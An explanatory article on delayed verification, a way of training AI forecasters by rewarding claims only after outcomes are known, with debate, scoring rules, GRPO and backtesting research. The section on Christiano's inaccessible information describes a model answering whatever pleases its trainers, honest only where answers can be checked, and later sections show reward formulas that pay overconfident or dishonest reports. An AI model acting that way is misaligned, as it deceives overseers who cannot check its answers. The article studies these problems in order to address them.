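# Delayed verification: rewarding AI claims only once the outcome is known

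## Claims that nobody can check yet

Delayed verification is a way of training an AI system in which trainers withhold the reward for a claim until they have observed the outcome it concerns. It suits claims such as a prediction that a pump bracket made from a new alloy will survive two years of use without cracking. Suppose an AI system makes this claim to an engineer who has to decide whether to fit the bracket. The system supplies several pages on grain structure and crack growth, but the engineer is not a metallurgist and cannot tell whether they are right. In two years, an inspector will look at the bracket and see whether it has cracked.

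The inspector's recorded finding is the claim's resolution. The inspector is the resolver, which is the person, written source or program used to decide how a claim turned out. The two years between the claim and its resolution are the horizon.

### Reward, and an overseer who knows less than the model

Developers train many AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer, so it can learn to do things its trainers cannot. But the scorer does have to recognise a good attempt. If the scorer gives high rewards to false answers that look right, the model learns to produce them.

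*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. Such a contract rewards lazy and incorrect answers. The engineer with the bracket is in the layperson's position, and so is any overseer (the person who supervises and scores the model) once the model's knowledge exceeds theirs. Work on this problem is usually called scalable oversight, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as the attempt to let a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model.

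*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists several reasons an overseer might fall short, including biases, missing knowledge of the field and limited capacity to work through a long problem. These are limits of the person, and someone better informed with more time would have fewer of them. The bracket poses a different kind of difficulty. Even the best metallurgist in the world, with unlimited time, would still be unsure, because part of the answer depends on future loads and weather.

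### How a debate narrows to a fact

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposes debate as a way to help the overseer. Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

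"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when a debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge has then heard only one of a huge number of possible exchanges, and relies on the debaters' skill to ensure that the others would have ended the same way.

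Irving and his co-authors describe the gain from debate using complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. H(q) is the verdict a judge reaches alone on a question q. In reinforcement learning, the model supplies an answer x and the judge only checks it, so the method can handle questions of the form ∃x. H(q, x), meaning that some x exists that the judge would accept. In a debate of two statements, an opponent replies with y, so the first debater needs an x that the judge would accept whatever the reply, written ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ and ∀. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations (polynomial time) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

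A weak judge can settle a dispute over how many primes there are below some huge number by testing a single number. One debater states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves is false too, and the opponent says which. They keep splitting the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Barnes and colleagues used a looser version with human debaters and physics puzzles. The debaters pick one disputed claim, the next round concerns only that claim, and the judge's view of the last round decides the whole debate. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's summary for general readers, describes debates narrowing to "simpler and simpler factual disputes".

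However long the formula grows, it still ends with H, a check that the judge can carry out on the spot. Suppose one debater says that the bracket will last because the stress on it stays below the level at which laboratory samples cracked. The second objects that the samples were dry, while the pump stands in sea spray. The first replies that even in salt water, a crack in this alloy grows too slowly to matter within two years. They now disagree about a growth rate, and if nobody has measured it, neither debater has evidence to show the judge.

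Irving and colleagues recognized this limit, noting that debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the bracket case, the evidence does not exist yet, but in their one experiment it did. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits by uncovering one pixel at a time for a third program, the judge. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters, one honest and one lying, chose the six pixels and the lie was fixed in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not forge any.

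A debater might offer to simulate the two years instead. If the simulation involves no randomness, the halving trick works, and the dispute shrinks to one step that the judge can check. But if every step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the chance events so that each step looks plausible while the end result is very improbable. Irving and his co-authors left that problem open, and it applies here because a crack grows partly by chance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised a broader doubt about whether the truth has the advantage in a debate when the statements are hard to fact-check.

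### What the overseer can do at that point

When an argument depends on a fact that nobody present can demonstrate, the engineer can trust a source, run a test now, judge the reasoning as it stands, or wait for the outcome.

Trusting a source works best for facts that someone has already established. Dunn (2024), in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, concluded that people would struggle to judge even simple claims by powerful models with very high accuracy, and recommended that models cite several reliable sources and that the evaluator consult one more. This is good advice for claims about a steel that engineers have used for decades, but a new alloy has no service record to cite.

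An experiment can sometimes test a claim without a long wait for the outcome. Two participants in an online discussion of debate considered an example in which an inventor shows a boss a box that supposedly makes electricity forever, and an employee argues against him. The employee says that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss does not know the physics. The inventor impresses the boss by using the box to power a device, and points out that the sun and stars have never been seen to stop either. The participant who proposed the example remarked that "waiting for the sun and stars to burn out isn't very practical". The other replied that the debaters could break the employee's claim down until they disagreed about the result of a particular experiment, which the boss could then perform.

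The first participant objected that the boss would need ideas such as entropy and potential energy to get from a feasible number of experiments to a verdict on all such machines, and the boss is assumed to lack those ideas. The other answered that the boss has to settle only the one point still in dispute. That reply holds as long as an able opponent would have attacked any weak link between the experiment and the conclusion. With an experiment, the boss doesn't have to wait, but how the result bears on the claim is still a matter of argument.

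The engineer can likewise shake the bracket for three weeks at double the load, and anyone can see whether it cracks. The claim that this test predicts how the bracket will hold up over two years of ordinary use is a separate one, and it could be false, for example because corrosion takes time whatever the load.

The engineer could also score the argument on its merits today. There is a serious case for this, mainly that it rewards the model for good reasoning and not for luck, but it is hard for the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate for safety. The version posted online by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as one weakness that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, so that no chain of deductions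 leads to them. Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem with a puzzle about how a slinky (a toy spring) behaves. Videos showed the answer beyond doubt, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation, and the team decided to avoid such questions. They did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence for an answer but can't explain why it is true.

Under delayed verification, the judge needs only to recognise the outcome, and does not have to follow or even read the AI's argument. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there could train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions and get accurate predictions for many days ahead, which they could check by looking at the sky. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on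 how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseers can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they do not understand the argument. He said that if they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things that the AI could do.

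Signing off on a bracket before anyone knows whether it will hold is risky, because people have to rely on it in the meantime. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends delaying decisions that might be catastrophic in order to gather more data. Delayed verification postpones only the reward, so the engineer may fit the bracket at once. Because one bracket may hold by luck, the reward has to reflect how confident the model was over many claims, and scoring formulas are used to calculate it.

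### Soon, late, only if someone acts, never

How much waiting helps depends on whether and when a claim resolves. If the claim is that a bracket will pass tomorrow's load test, the overseer can reward it within the same stretch of training, and the delay hardly matters. A claim that takes two years to resolve will also get a definite answer, but by then the developer may have replaced the model that made it.

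Some claims can be checked only if someone acts. "This bracket would last two years on an offshore pump" can't be checked while the firm keeps all its pumps on land, so somebody has to pay for a trial. The overseer's choices also determine which claims can be checked. An engineer who rejects every bracket that the model doubts will never find out whether the doubts were sound. Once the firm has chosen one of two alloys for a pump's bracket, nobody can observe how the other would have done in that pump over the same two years. The nearest substitute is to assign the two alloys to many pumps at random and compare how often each cracks.

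Other claims never resolve. For example, nobody can check whether a crack in a bracket started at a tiny casting flaw once the scrapyard has melted the bracket down. Careless wording can also prevent a claim from resolving. Even after two years, no resolver could say whether "The bracket will perform well" came true.

### Christiano on inaccessible information

Christiano (2020) made a related distinction in *Inaccessible Information*. His first example is a model that predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. Its developers can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may build up a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but the developers have nothing to compare that picture with. Christiano calls her words accessible information and her thoughts inaccessible. In another of his examples, which is close to the bracket case, "Will the machine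 break tomorrow?" is accessible, while "Is there hard-to-observe damage in this component?" is not.

Under Christiano's definition, information is accessible if people can check it directly, using other accessible information, or if it comes by transfer, meaning that the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets this answer right. He held that developers certainly cannot check predictions about the far future directly, which leaves transfer. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour or day might also be right about the next year, for instance if it had learned something like a full simulation of the physics. Christiano called this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and did not know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

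He counts a claim as directly checkable if people can test it even once "over the course of my training process", so which claims are accessible depends on how long training lasts. If a developer can still assign rewards after two years, whether the bracket survives the year becomes accessible. Hidden damage that never causes a crack remains inaccessible, as do Alice's thoughts.

The difference matters because of what a model may learn when its trainers reward answers that merely seem plausible. Christiano describes a policy of answering every question with whatever will make the person training the model happiest. This policy gives the model's best estimate when the trainers can check the answer, because no other answer earns as much reward, but it gives whatever sounds most believable when they can't. Once a model understands enough about its own training, he argues, this policy earns at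 least as much reward as honest reporting. Delaying the reward until the inspection therefore gives the model a reason to be accurate about cracks within two years, but no direct reason to be accurate about damage that no inspection will find.

He did not think people could get by on accessible outcomes alone either. He expected a company run entirely on experiments with easily checked metrics to use up every resource it could not measure, including customer goodwill and code quality. He also thought it was a bad idea to judge plans only by their very long-term consequences. He thought people need a running judgement of how well things are going, and that this judgement depends on inaccessible facts. An AI system rewarded only if a bracket holds for two years has no reason to mention that the bracket will be impossible to repair in the third year.

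## How a reward is paid after the outcome

To train a model on claims about brackets, the engineer's firm has to word each claim so that someone else can settle it later without asking what the model meant. "An inspector will find no crack in bracket 14 in the dye test on 1 March 2029" includes a deadline and the source that will settle it. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe published by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses prompts that follow the same pattern. Each prompt contains a question, background material, the conditions under which the answer counts as yes, and a closing time. The model replies with its probability of yes, a number between 0 and 1.

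Before replying, the model may reason at length or search for information. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first word of reasoning to the final probability. The firm stores the whole rollout because the training algorithm will later make its exact words more or less likely. The stored copy also fixes the probability, so nobody can adjust it once news of the pump starts to come in.

The firm then waits until the deadline, when the inspector records a finding. A program converts the finding into a number y, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. The program calculates a score from y and the stored probability p, and attaches it to the rollout as the reward. It then passes the rollout and its reward to the training algorithm, which updates the model.

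### Why the honest probability scores best

The firm needs to choose the scoring formula carefully, because some formulas reward overconfidence. Suppose the firm sets the reward equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and the bracket has a 70% chance of surviving. A model that reports 0.7 receives 0.7 if the bracket survives and 0.3 if it cracks, which averages 0.58. A model that reports 1 receives 1 if the bracket survives and 0 if it cracks, which averages 0.7. Training with this formula therefore teaches the model to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

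A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probability it actually believes, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to forecast, uses this stricter condition. Two common formulas are strictly proper.

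The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (p − y)². Lower is better, so trainers use its negative as the reward. If the true probability is q, the expected reward is:

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²
= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

Only the term −(p − q)² depends on the report. It is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so it is ln p if the claim comes true and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected reward and its slope are:

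q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)
slope = (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected reward is highest at p = q.

"True probability" here means the chance given the model's information, and better information can improve the score too. Suppose 70% of all brackets survive. A model that reports 0.7 for every bracket is perfectly calibrated, because its stated probabilities match how often the claims come true, and its average Brier score is 0.21. Now suppose half the brackets come from a good batch with a 95% chance of surviving and half from a bad one with a 45% chance. A model that identifies each bracket's batch and reports 0.95 or 0.45 accordingly is equally well calibrated, but its average score is about 0.15.

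### Limiting the damage from one bad forecast

The Brier reward never falls below −1, but the log reward has no lower limit. If the model reports 0.99 and the bracket cracks, the Brier reward is −0.98 and the log reward is −4.6. If it reports 0.9999, the Brier reward hardly changes, but the log reward falls to −9.2. An update combines the results of a batch of claims, and under the log score one very confident miss can outweigh many ordinary results. The next batch may contain no such miss, so successive updates can change the model in quite different directions.

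The forecasting company Mantic trained a model on about 10,000 questions and described the work in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Its researchers found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. They suggested this could be because the Brier score is bounded, which makes the estimated direction of each update less variable.

A trainer who prefers the log score can cap the penalty. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) did not let the reward fall below −5. But a cap can give a dishonest report a higher expected reward than an honest one. If a model's estimate of an event's probability is 1% and it reports 0.01, its expected log reward is −0.056. If it reports 0 instead, the reward is 0 when the event doesn't happen and −5 when it does, for an average of −0.050. Ye and colleagues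 likewise note that the log score stops being exactly proper once a program sets a minimum probability.

The Brier score stays proper without a cap, but it barely penalizes small errors near 0 and 1. Reporting 0 for an event with a 1% chance lowers the model's reward by an average of only 0.0001. For a firm that worries mainly about rare failures, more stable training may not make up for such a small penalty.

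### Comparing several attempts at the same question

Even a careless forecaster scores well on an easy question, so training algorithms judge an attempt by comparing its score with a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate model to estimate this baseline. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a separate model, which Levy estimates saves about 40% of the memory.

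GRPO has the model attempt one question several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average. The algorithm makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the two right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the two wrong ones have −0.5.

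If all four attempts at the maths question were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Forecasts rarely have this problem, because two different probabilities almost always earn different Brier scores. Mantic's researchers said this is why they could train with groups of only eight.

Suppose that in four rollouts the model estimates the probability that a bracket will survive as 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. The true probability is 0.7, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the bracket survives, the rewards are about −0.20, −0.12, −0.06 and −0.02, with a mean of −0.10. The table shows each rollout's advantage under both outcomes, and the average of the two weighted by the outcomes' true probabilities.

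| Report | Advantage if the bracket survives | Advantage if it cracks | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| 0.65 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| 0.75 | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| 0.85 | +0.08 | −0.22 | −0.01 |

If the bracket survives, training favours 0.85, the most overconfident report. If it cracks, training favours 0.55, which is too low. Over many such claims, the reports near 0.7 (0.65 and 0.75) earn the most reward, because cracks are less common but bring a larger penalty for overconfidence.

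The firm needs more brackets. More rollouts on this one would not help because they all share the same outcome, so if the bracket survives, the highest report scores best however many rollouts there are. Over ten independent claims, each with a 70% chance of coming true, a model that always reports 0.85 outscores one that always reports 0.75 about 15% of the time and ties with it another 23%. Over a hundred such claims, it outscores the other model only about 1% of the time.

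Levy tested how much harm this luck does. He trained a small model in three ways on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. First, he rewarded answers for being close to the correct number. Second, he treated the correct number as a percentage chance, drew yes or no at random with that chance, and scored the model's answer against the draw. Third, he rewarded only correct formatting. The model trained on the true numbers reached about 75% correct. With random draws it averaged about 65% after 512 examples, slightly below the 67.5% it reached when rewarded only for formatting. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, they ended up answering 50% to everything.

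One way to reduce the effect of luck is to reward the model for matching a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Levy had more success with this, and the forum post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* also describes training on market prices as more stable, though with "limits and biases". The price is available immediately, so this is not delayed verification, and the model is not rewarded for correcting the market's mistakes. The forum poster later switched to real outcomes and reported much larger gains, but also used larger models and better sources of information, so the gains may not be due to the switch.

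### A division that rewards overconfidence

Levy's poor results with outcomes may have another cause. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Levy kept this step. In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, he said he regretted not applying later findings about the step to his outcome-based experiments, and that this omission weakened their results.

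The rewards for the four reports have a standard deviation of about 0.07 if the bracket survives and 0.16 if it cracks. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the penalty for a confident miss relative to the gain from a confident hit. The expected advantages become −0.65, −0.05, +0.30 and +0.40, which wrongly makes 0.85 the best of the four reports.

When groups are large, training with this division favours reporting a probability given by a formula that Ye and colleagues derived. For these four reports, the formula gives 0.84 instead of 0.7. If the model then moves its reports to a narrow range around 0.84, the formula gives about 0.92, and the target keeps rising towards 1.

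Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this drift in an experiment with the log score. They made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true probability, and trained a minimal model to state it. With the division, the model learned to give the highest number it could when the true probability was above one half and the lowest when it was below. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

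They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict whether disrupting a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error on new genes was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The result without the division also shows that training can work with an unbounded score.

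In tests by Ye and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation likewise worsened forecasts' Brier and log scores but left accuracy about the same. They add that when a question has more than two possible answers, the division can flatten the probabilities or shift them from one answer to another instead of causing overconfidence. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, dropped the division because it reduces the large penalties that a model learns calibration from. Mantic's researchers left it out too.

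A proper scoring rule guarantees only that an honest report has the best expected score, and training may still fail to produce honest reports. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) accepts that a reward such as the Brier score can in principle train calibrated forecasters, but reports that in practice this training makes calibration worse.

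Training on known outcomes can work even with a modest number of them. The Thinking Machines recipe trains a model with 27 billion parameters on 1,024 questions about events that had already happened, with 32 rollouts per question. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so a model that always answers 0.5 earns 0.75. On later questions held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.800 to 0.829, though it reached 0.826 halfway through, fell to 0.807 and then recovered. Always answering with the share of training questions that came out yes would have earned 0.771.

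### FutureWorld

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that runs the whole process on events that have not happened yet. Each day, the system gathers upcoming events from a pool of 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into an average of about 2,000 yes-or-no questions. One question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are unimportant, unsafe or impossible to settle from public evidence. The system then picks 500 of the rest, balancing the subjects and avoiding questions that are too alike.

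At 20:00 the model being trained receives the day's questions. It makes four rollouts on each and has to search the web at least once per rollout before giving a probability. The system saves every search, its results and the final answer. At 20:30 the next day it looks up what happened, using a separate procedure for each type of source. It then adds the outcomes and the rewards, which are negative Brier scores, to the saved rollouts and updates the model with GRPO. An answer without a valid probability gets −1, the same as the worst possible forecast. The update trains the model on its own reasoning and searches but not on the text of the search results, because the model didn't write it.

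Han and colleagues had to modify existing training software to do this, because it is normally designed to receive the reward as soon as the model has answered. They trained three openly available models: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with about 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All the experiments ran on two graphics processors. Training lasted eight days, which limited each model to at most 4,000 questions. The models learned from fewer than that because the researchers discarded questions whose answers were not available in time.

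The researchers saved a copy of each model after every day of training. At the end, they gave every copy the same questions about the following day. Accuracy, counting any probability of at least 0.5 as a yes, generally rose with each day of training, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. After eight days, the models did better than the untrained versions in most subject areas. In a separate four-day run with the smallest model, performance generally improved as the researchers increased the number of questions per day.

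Every copy answered the same questions, so easier questions cannot explain the improvement. But one day's questions are a narrow sample. When the researchers ran leading commercial and open models on FutureWorld's harder daily benchmark for four days, every model's score dropped sharply on the third day, probably because the mix of questions changes from day to day.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the required format. On one day of the harder benchmark, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored zero, mostly because it did not follow the format instructions. For the Brier score, the researchers counted an invalid answer as a forecast of 0.5, so better formatting alone would improve the score only if the model's probabilities already scored better than a constant 0.5.

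Most of the trained models also did better than the untrained ones on the benchmark, which includes multiple-choice and numerical questions they had not been trained on. The researchers used relatively simple questions for this comparison because the harder ones were often too difficult for both groups.

The fall in calibration error is a little surprising. Han and colleagues describe GRPO as normalising rewards within each group. If that included dividing by the standard deviation, calibration improved despite a step that made it much worse in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. Eight days may have been too short for overconfidence to build up, or the untrained models may have been so badly calibrated that almost any feedback helped.

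FutureWorld's delay is only one day. If its questions took as long to resolve as the claim about the bracket, it would issue 365,000 of them before the first reward arrived.

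## Training on past events instead of waiting

Most developers who train forecasters avoid the wait by using events that have already happened. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, so it has no information about later events. Suppose a model's cutoff is January 2025 and a bracket cracked in June 2025. The firm can give the model what engineers knew about the bracket in February 2025, ask how likely it is to last the year, and look up the inspector's finding straight away.

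Backtesting means asking a model about events that are already settled but happened after the latest information it was given. Researchers use it both to test models and to train them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, chose it for training because waiting for events to resolve would have been too slow. Backtesting also lets a company wipe its bot's memory, change the instructions and run it on the same past question again (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*), which is impossible with a human forecaster.

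### Keeping the forecaster away from the answer

A backtest needs two sets of documents, one from before the question's date and one from after. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give them to two separate models. The predictor, which is the model being trained, receives only documents dated up to the moment of the forecast. The resolver receives the later ones.

The resolver in their experiment was Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model that they did not train. It never saw the predictor's forecasts or reasoning, so the predictor could not earn a higher reward by sounding convincing. If the resolver misread a news report, the mistake made the reward noisier but did not favour any particular way of arguing. The researchers discarded questions that the resolver could not settle with high confidence.

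Developers also use language models as judges that score another model's answer immediately. Such a judge reads the same material as the model it scores and may share its mistakes. The resolver in a backtest, by contrast, has evidence that did not exist at the time of the forecast. In the bracket example, the predictor reads the laboratory reports from February 2025, and the resolver reads the inspection report from the following winter.

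### Where the questions come from

Prediction markets are a convenient source of training questions, because people have already worded the questions and recorded the answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the market Polymarket. For each one, the researchers picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They later added 100,000 questions generated by a system from the company Lightning Rod Labs.

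Other teams have relied mainly on questions written by language models. The 5,120 training questions in *Future-as-Label* came from news articles and had forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025, with horizons of days to several weeks. Mantic used about 10,000 questions on events between August 2024 and December 2025. According to its post for Thinking Machines, Mantic ran its research software on every question before training and saved the findings, so every attempt at a question started from the same information.

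Chandak and his co-authors wanted questions with open answers, because a model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question still has an even chance of being right, and when it is right, training reinforces the bad reasoning. They had one language model read each news article and write up to three questions, each with background, a deadline, a source that would settle it and a short answer taken from the article. One question asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second language model removed ambiguous questions, kept the best one from each article and rewrote any wording that gave away the answer. The resulting public dataset, OpenForesight, has about 52,000 questions.

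Open answers need a different reward. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right, and another model checks whether it matches the true one. An adapted Brier score then gives:

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
−q² if it is wrong

Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Reporting q = p is the best it can do, and the expected score is:

p(2p − p²) − (1 − p)p² = p²

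A name with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, about 40% of its answers were "Unknown", given with almost no confidence. They then added one point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for the 10% name to 0.11. The extra point does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model still has no reason to misstate it. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. Rewarding only right answers, without the Brier term, led to poor calibration.

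### How much the training helped

All four teams reported better forecasts after training. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a 14-billion-parameter model's Brier score on 1,265 later Polymarket questions improved from 0.215 to 0.190. The second score comes from combining seven forecasts per question, which accounts for some of the improvement. OpenAI's o1, which is probably much larger, scored 0.202. Market prices at the same moments scored 0.151, so the improvement closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the trained model would have made $52 and o1 $39.

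Training on 100,000 questions also caused some answers to break down into gibberish or switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence. The researchers deducted reward for this, which made it less common but did not eliminate it.

*Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The untrained model was hardly better than always answering 50%, but two comparisons suggest that this much improvement was not easy to get. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model only improved its Brier score to 0.239, and an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

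Chandak and his co-authors trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster-8B, and tested it on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets they had not used for training. The model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters. It also answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B, though slightly fewer than some other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark made by another team, it was the most accurate model they tested.

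Mantic tested its model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems held in the second quarter of 2025. The tournament uses a logarithmic scale on which answering 50% to every question scores 0 and giving every actual outcome a probability of 100% scores 100. Training raised the score of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. This means the typical probability it gave to the actual outcome (the geometric mean) rose from about 65% to 69%. Without Mantic's research notes and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the score of an untrained model that had them.

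Mantic's training could have revealed answers to its test questions, because the training questions run to December 2025, several months after the test questions. The model had not seen the test questions themselves, but research notes for a training question from November could easily mention who won an election in May. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* avoided this problem by testing only on forecasts dated after the last training question had resolved.

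Most of these researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. All four people who wrote *Future-as-Label* work at Lightning Rod Labs, as do three of the five who wrote the Polymarket study, and Lightning Rod (2026) offers models trained to forecast in a customer's own field. Mantic is also a forecasting company, and it did its training with a tool made by Thinking Machines, which published Mantic's results. The OpenForesight team works at research institutes in Tübingen, and its data, code and models are public. Lightning Rod Labs has also released the data and model from *Future-as-Label*, so other people can check that result.

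### AI forecasters and the best humans

By late 2026, AI forecasters were roughly level with the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but comparing people in 2024 with AI systems in 2026 is clearly weaker than having both forecast the same questions.

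Metaculus runs such contests. Wilson (2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots in summer 2026, taking the top four places and six of the top ten.

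In September 2026, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Anyone can enter the cup, so the winner did not necessarily beat the best human forecasters.

These contests are weak evidence for training on outcomes, because a forecaster can do very well without it. In autumn 2025, Mantic's system beat most of the professionals in the Metaculus Cup using general-purpose models with no special training in forecasting. Hindustan Times reported that the winner of the September 2026 cup built his bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

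Questions about the effects of a decision may also be harder for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, says that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse. A conditional question asks, for example, how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the next election. The engineer often asks this kind of question, since she wants to know what would happen if she fitted the bracket.

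### When the model already knows the outcome

A backtest is misleading if information about the outcome reaches the model. This is called leakage, and it can happen through the model's own weights, even if the training text never mentions the question. For example, if the training text reports that the manufacturer withdrew an alloy in May 2025, the model has a strong hint about every bracket made from that alloy.

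Developers often do not know exactly where a model's knowledge ends. Qwen3, the family used in both *Future-as-Label* and OpenForesight, has no official cutoff. When Chandak and colleagues asked the models for their cutoff, the answers varied but were most often October 2023 or June 2024. To be safe, the researchers tested only on events after April 2025, when the developer released the weights. The test forecasts in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025, so the model's original training data might have included a little information about some of the events. The model had the same memory before the forecasting training and scored only 0.247, so memory cannot explain the improvement unless the training taught the model to use it better.

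Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) says this is because models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent. Its method checks the claims in a forecast's reasoning and bases the final forecast only on those that pass. *TEMPO* (2026) leaves the later knowledge in place and trains the model to choose evidence from before the date given in each question.

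Detecting this kind of leakage is difficult too. Testers usually compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff, and suspect leakage if the scores on earlier questions are much better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's knowledge becomes outdated, so even without leakage it forecasts better soon after its cutoff than a year later.

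Scoring more questions would not separate a model's forecasting skill from the effect of leakage, because the tester sees only the final score, which reflects both. A Brier score of 0.15 could come entirely from skill, or leaked information could have lowered it from 0.25. To tell the difference, the tester needs an outside reference, such as a similar model known not to have seen the outcomes.

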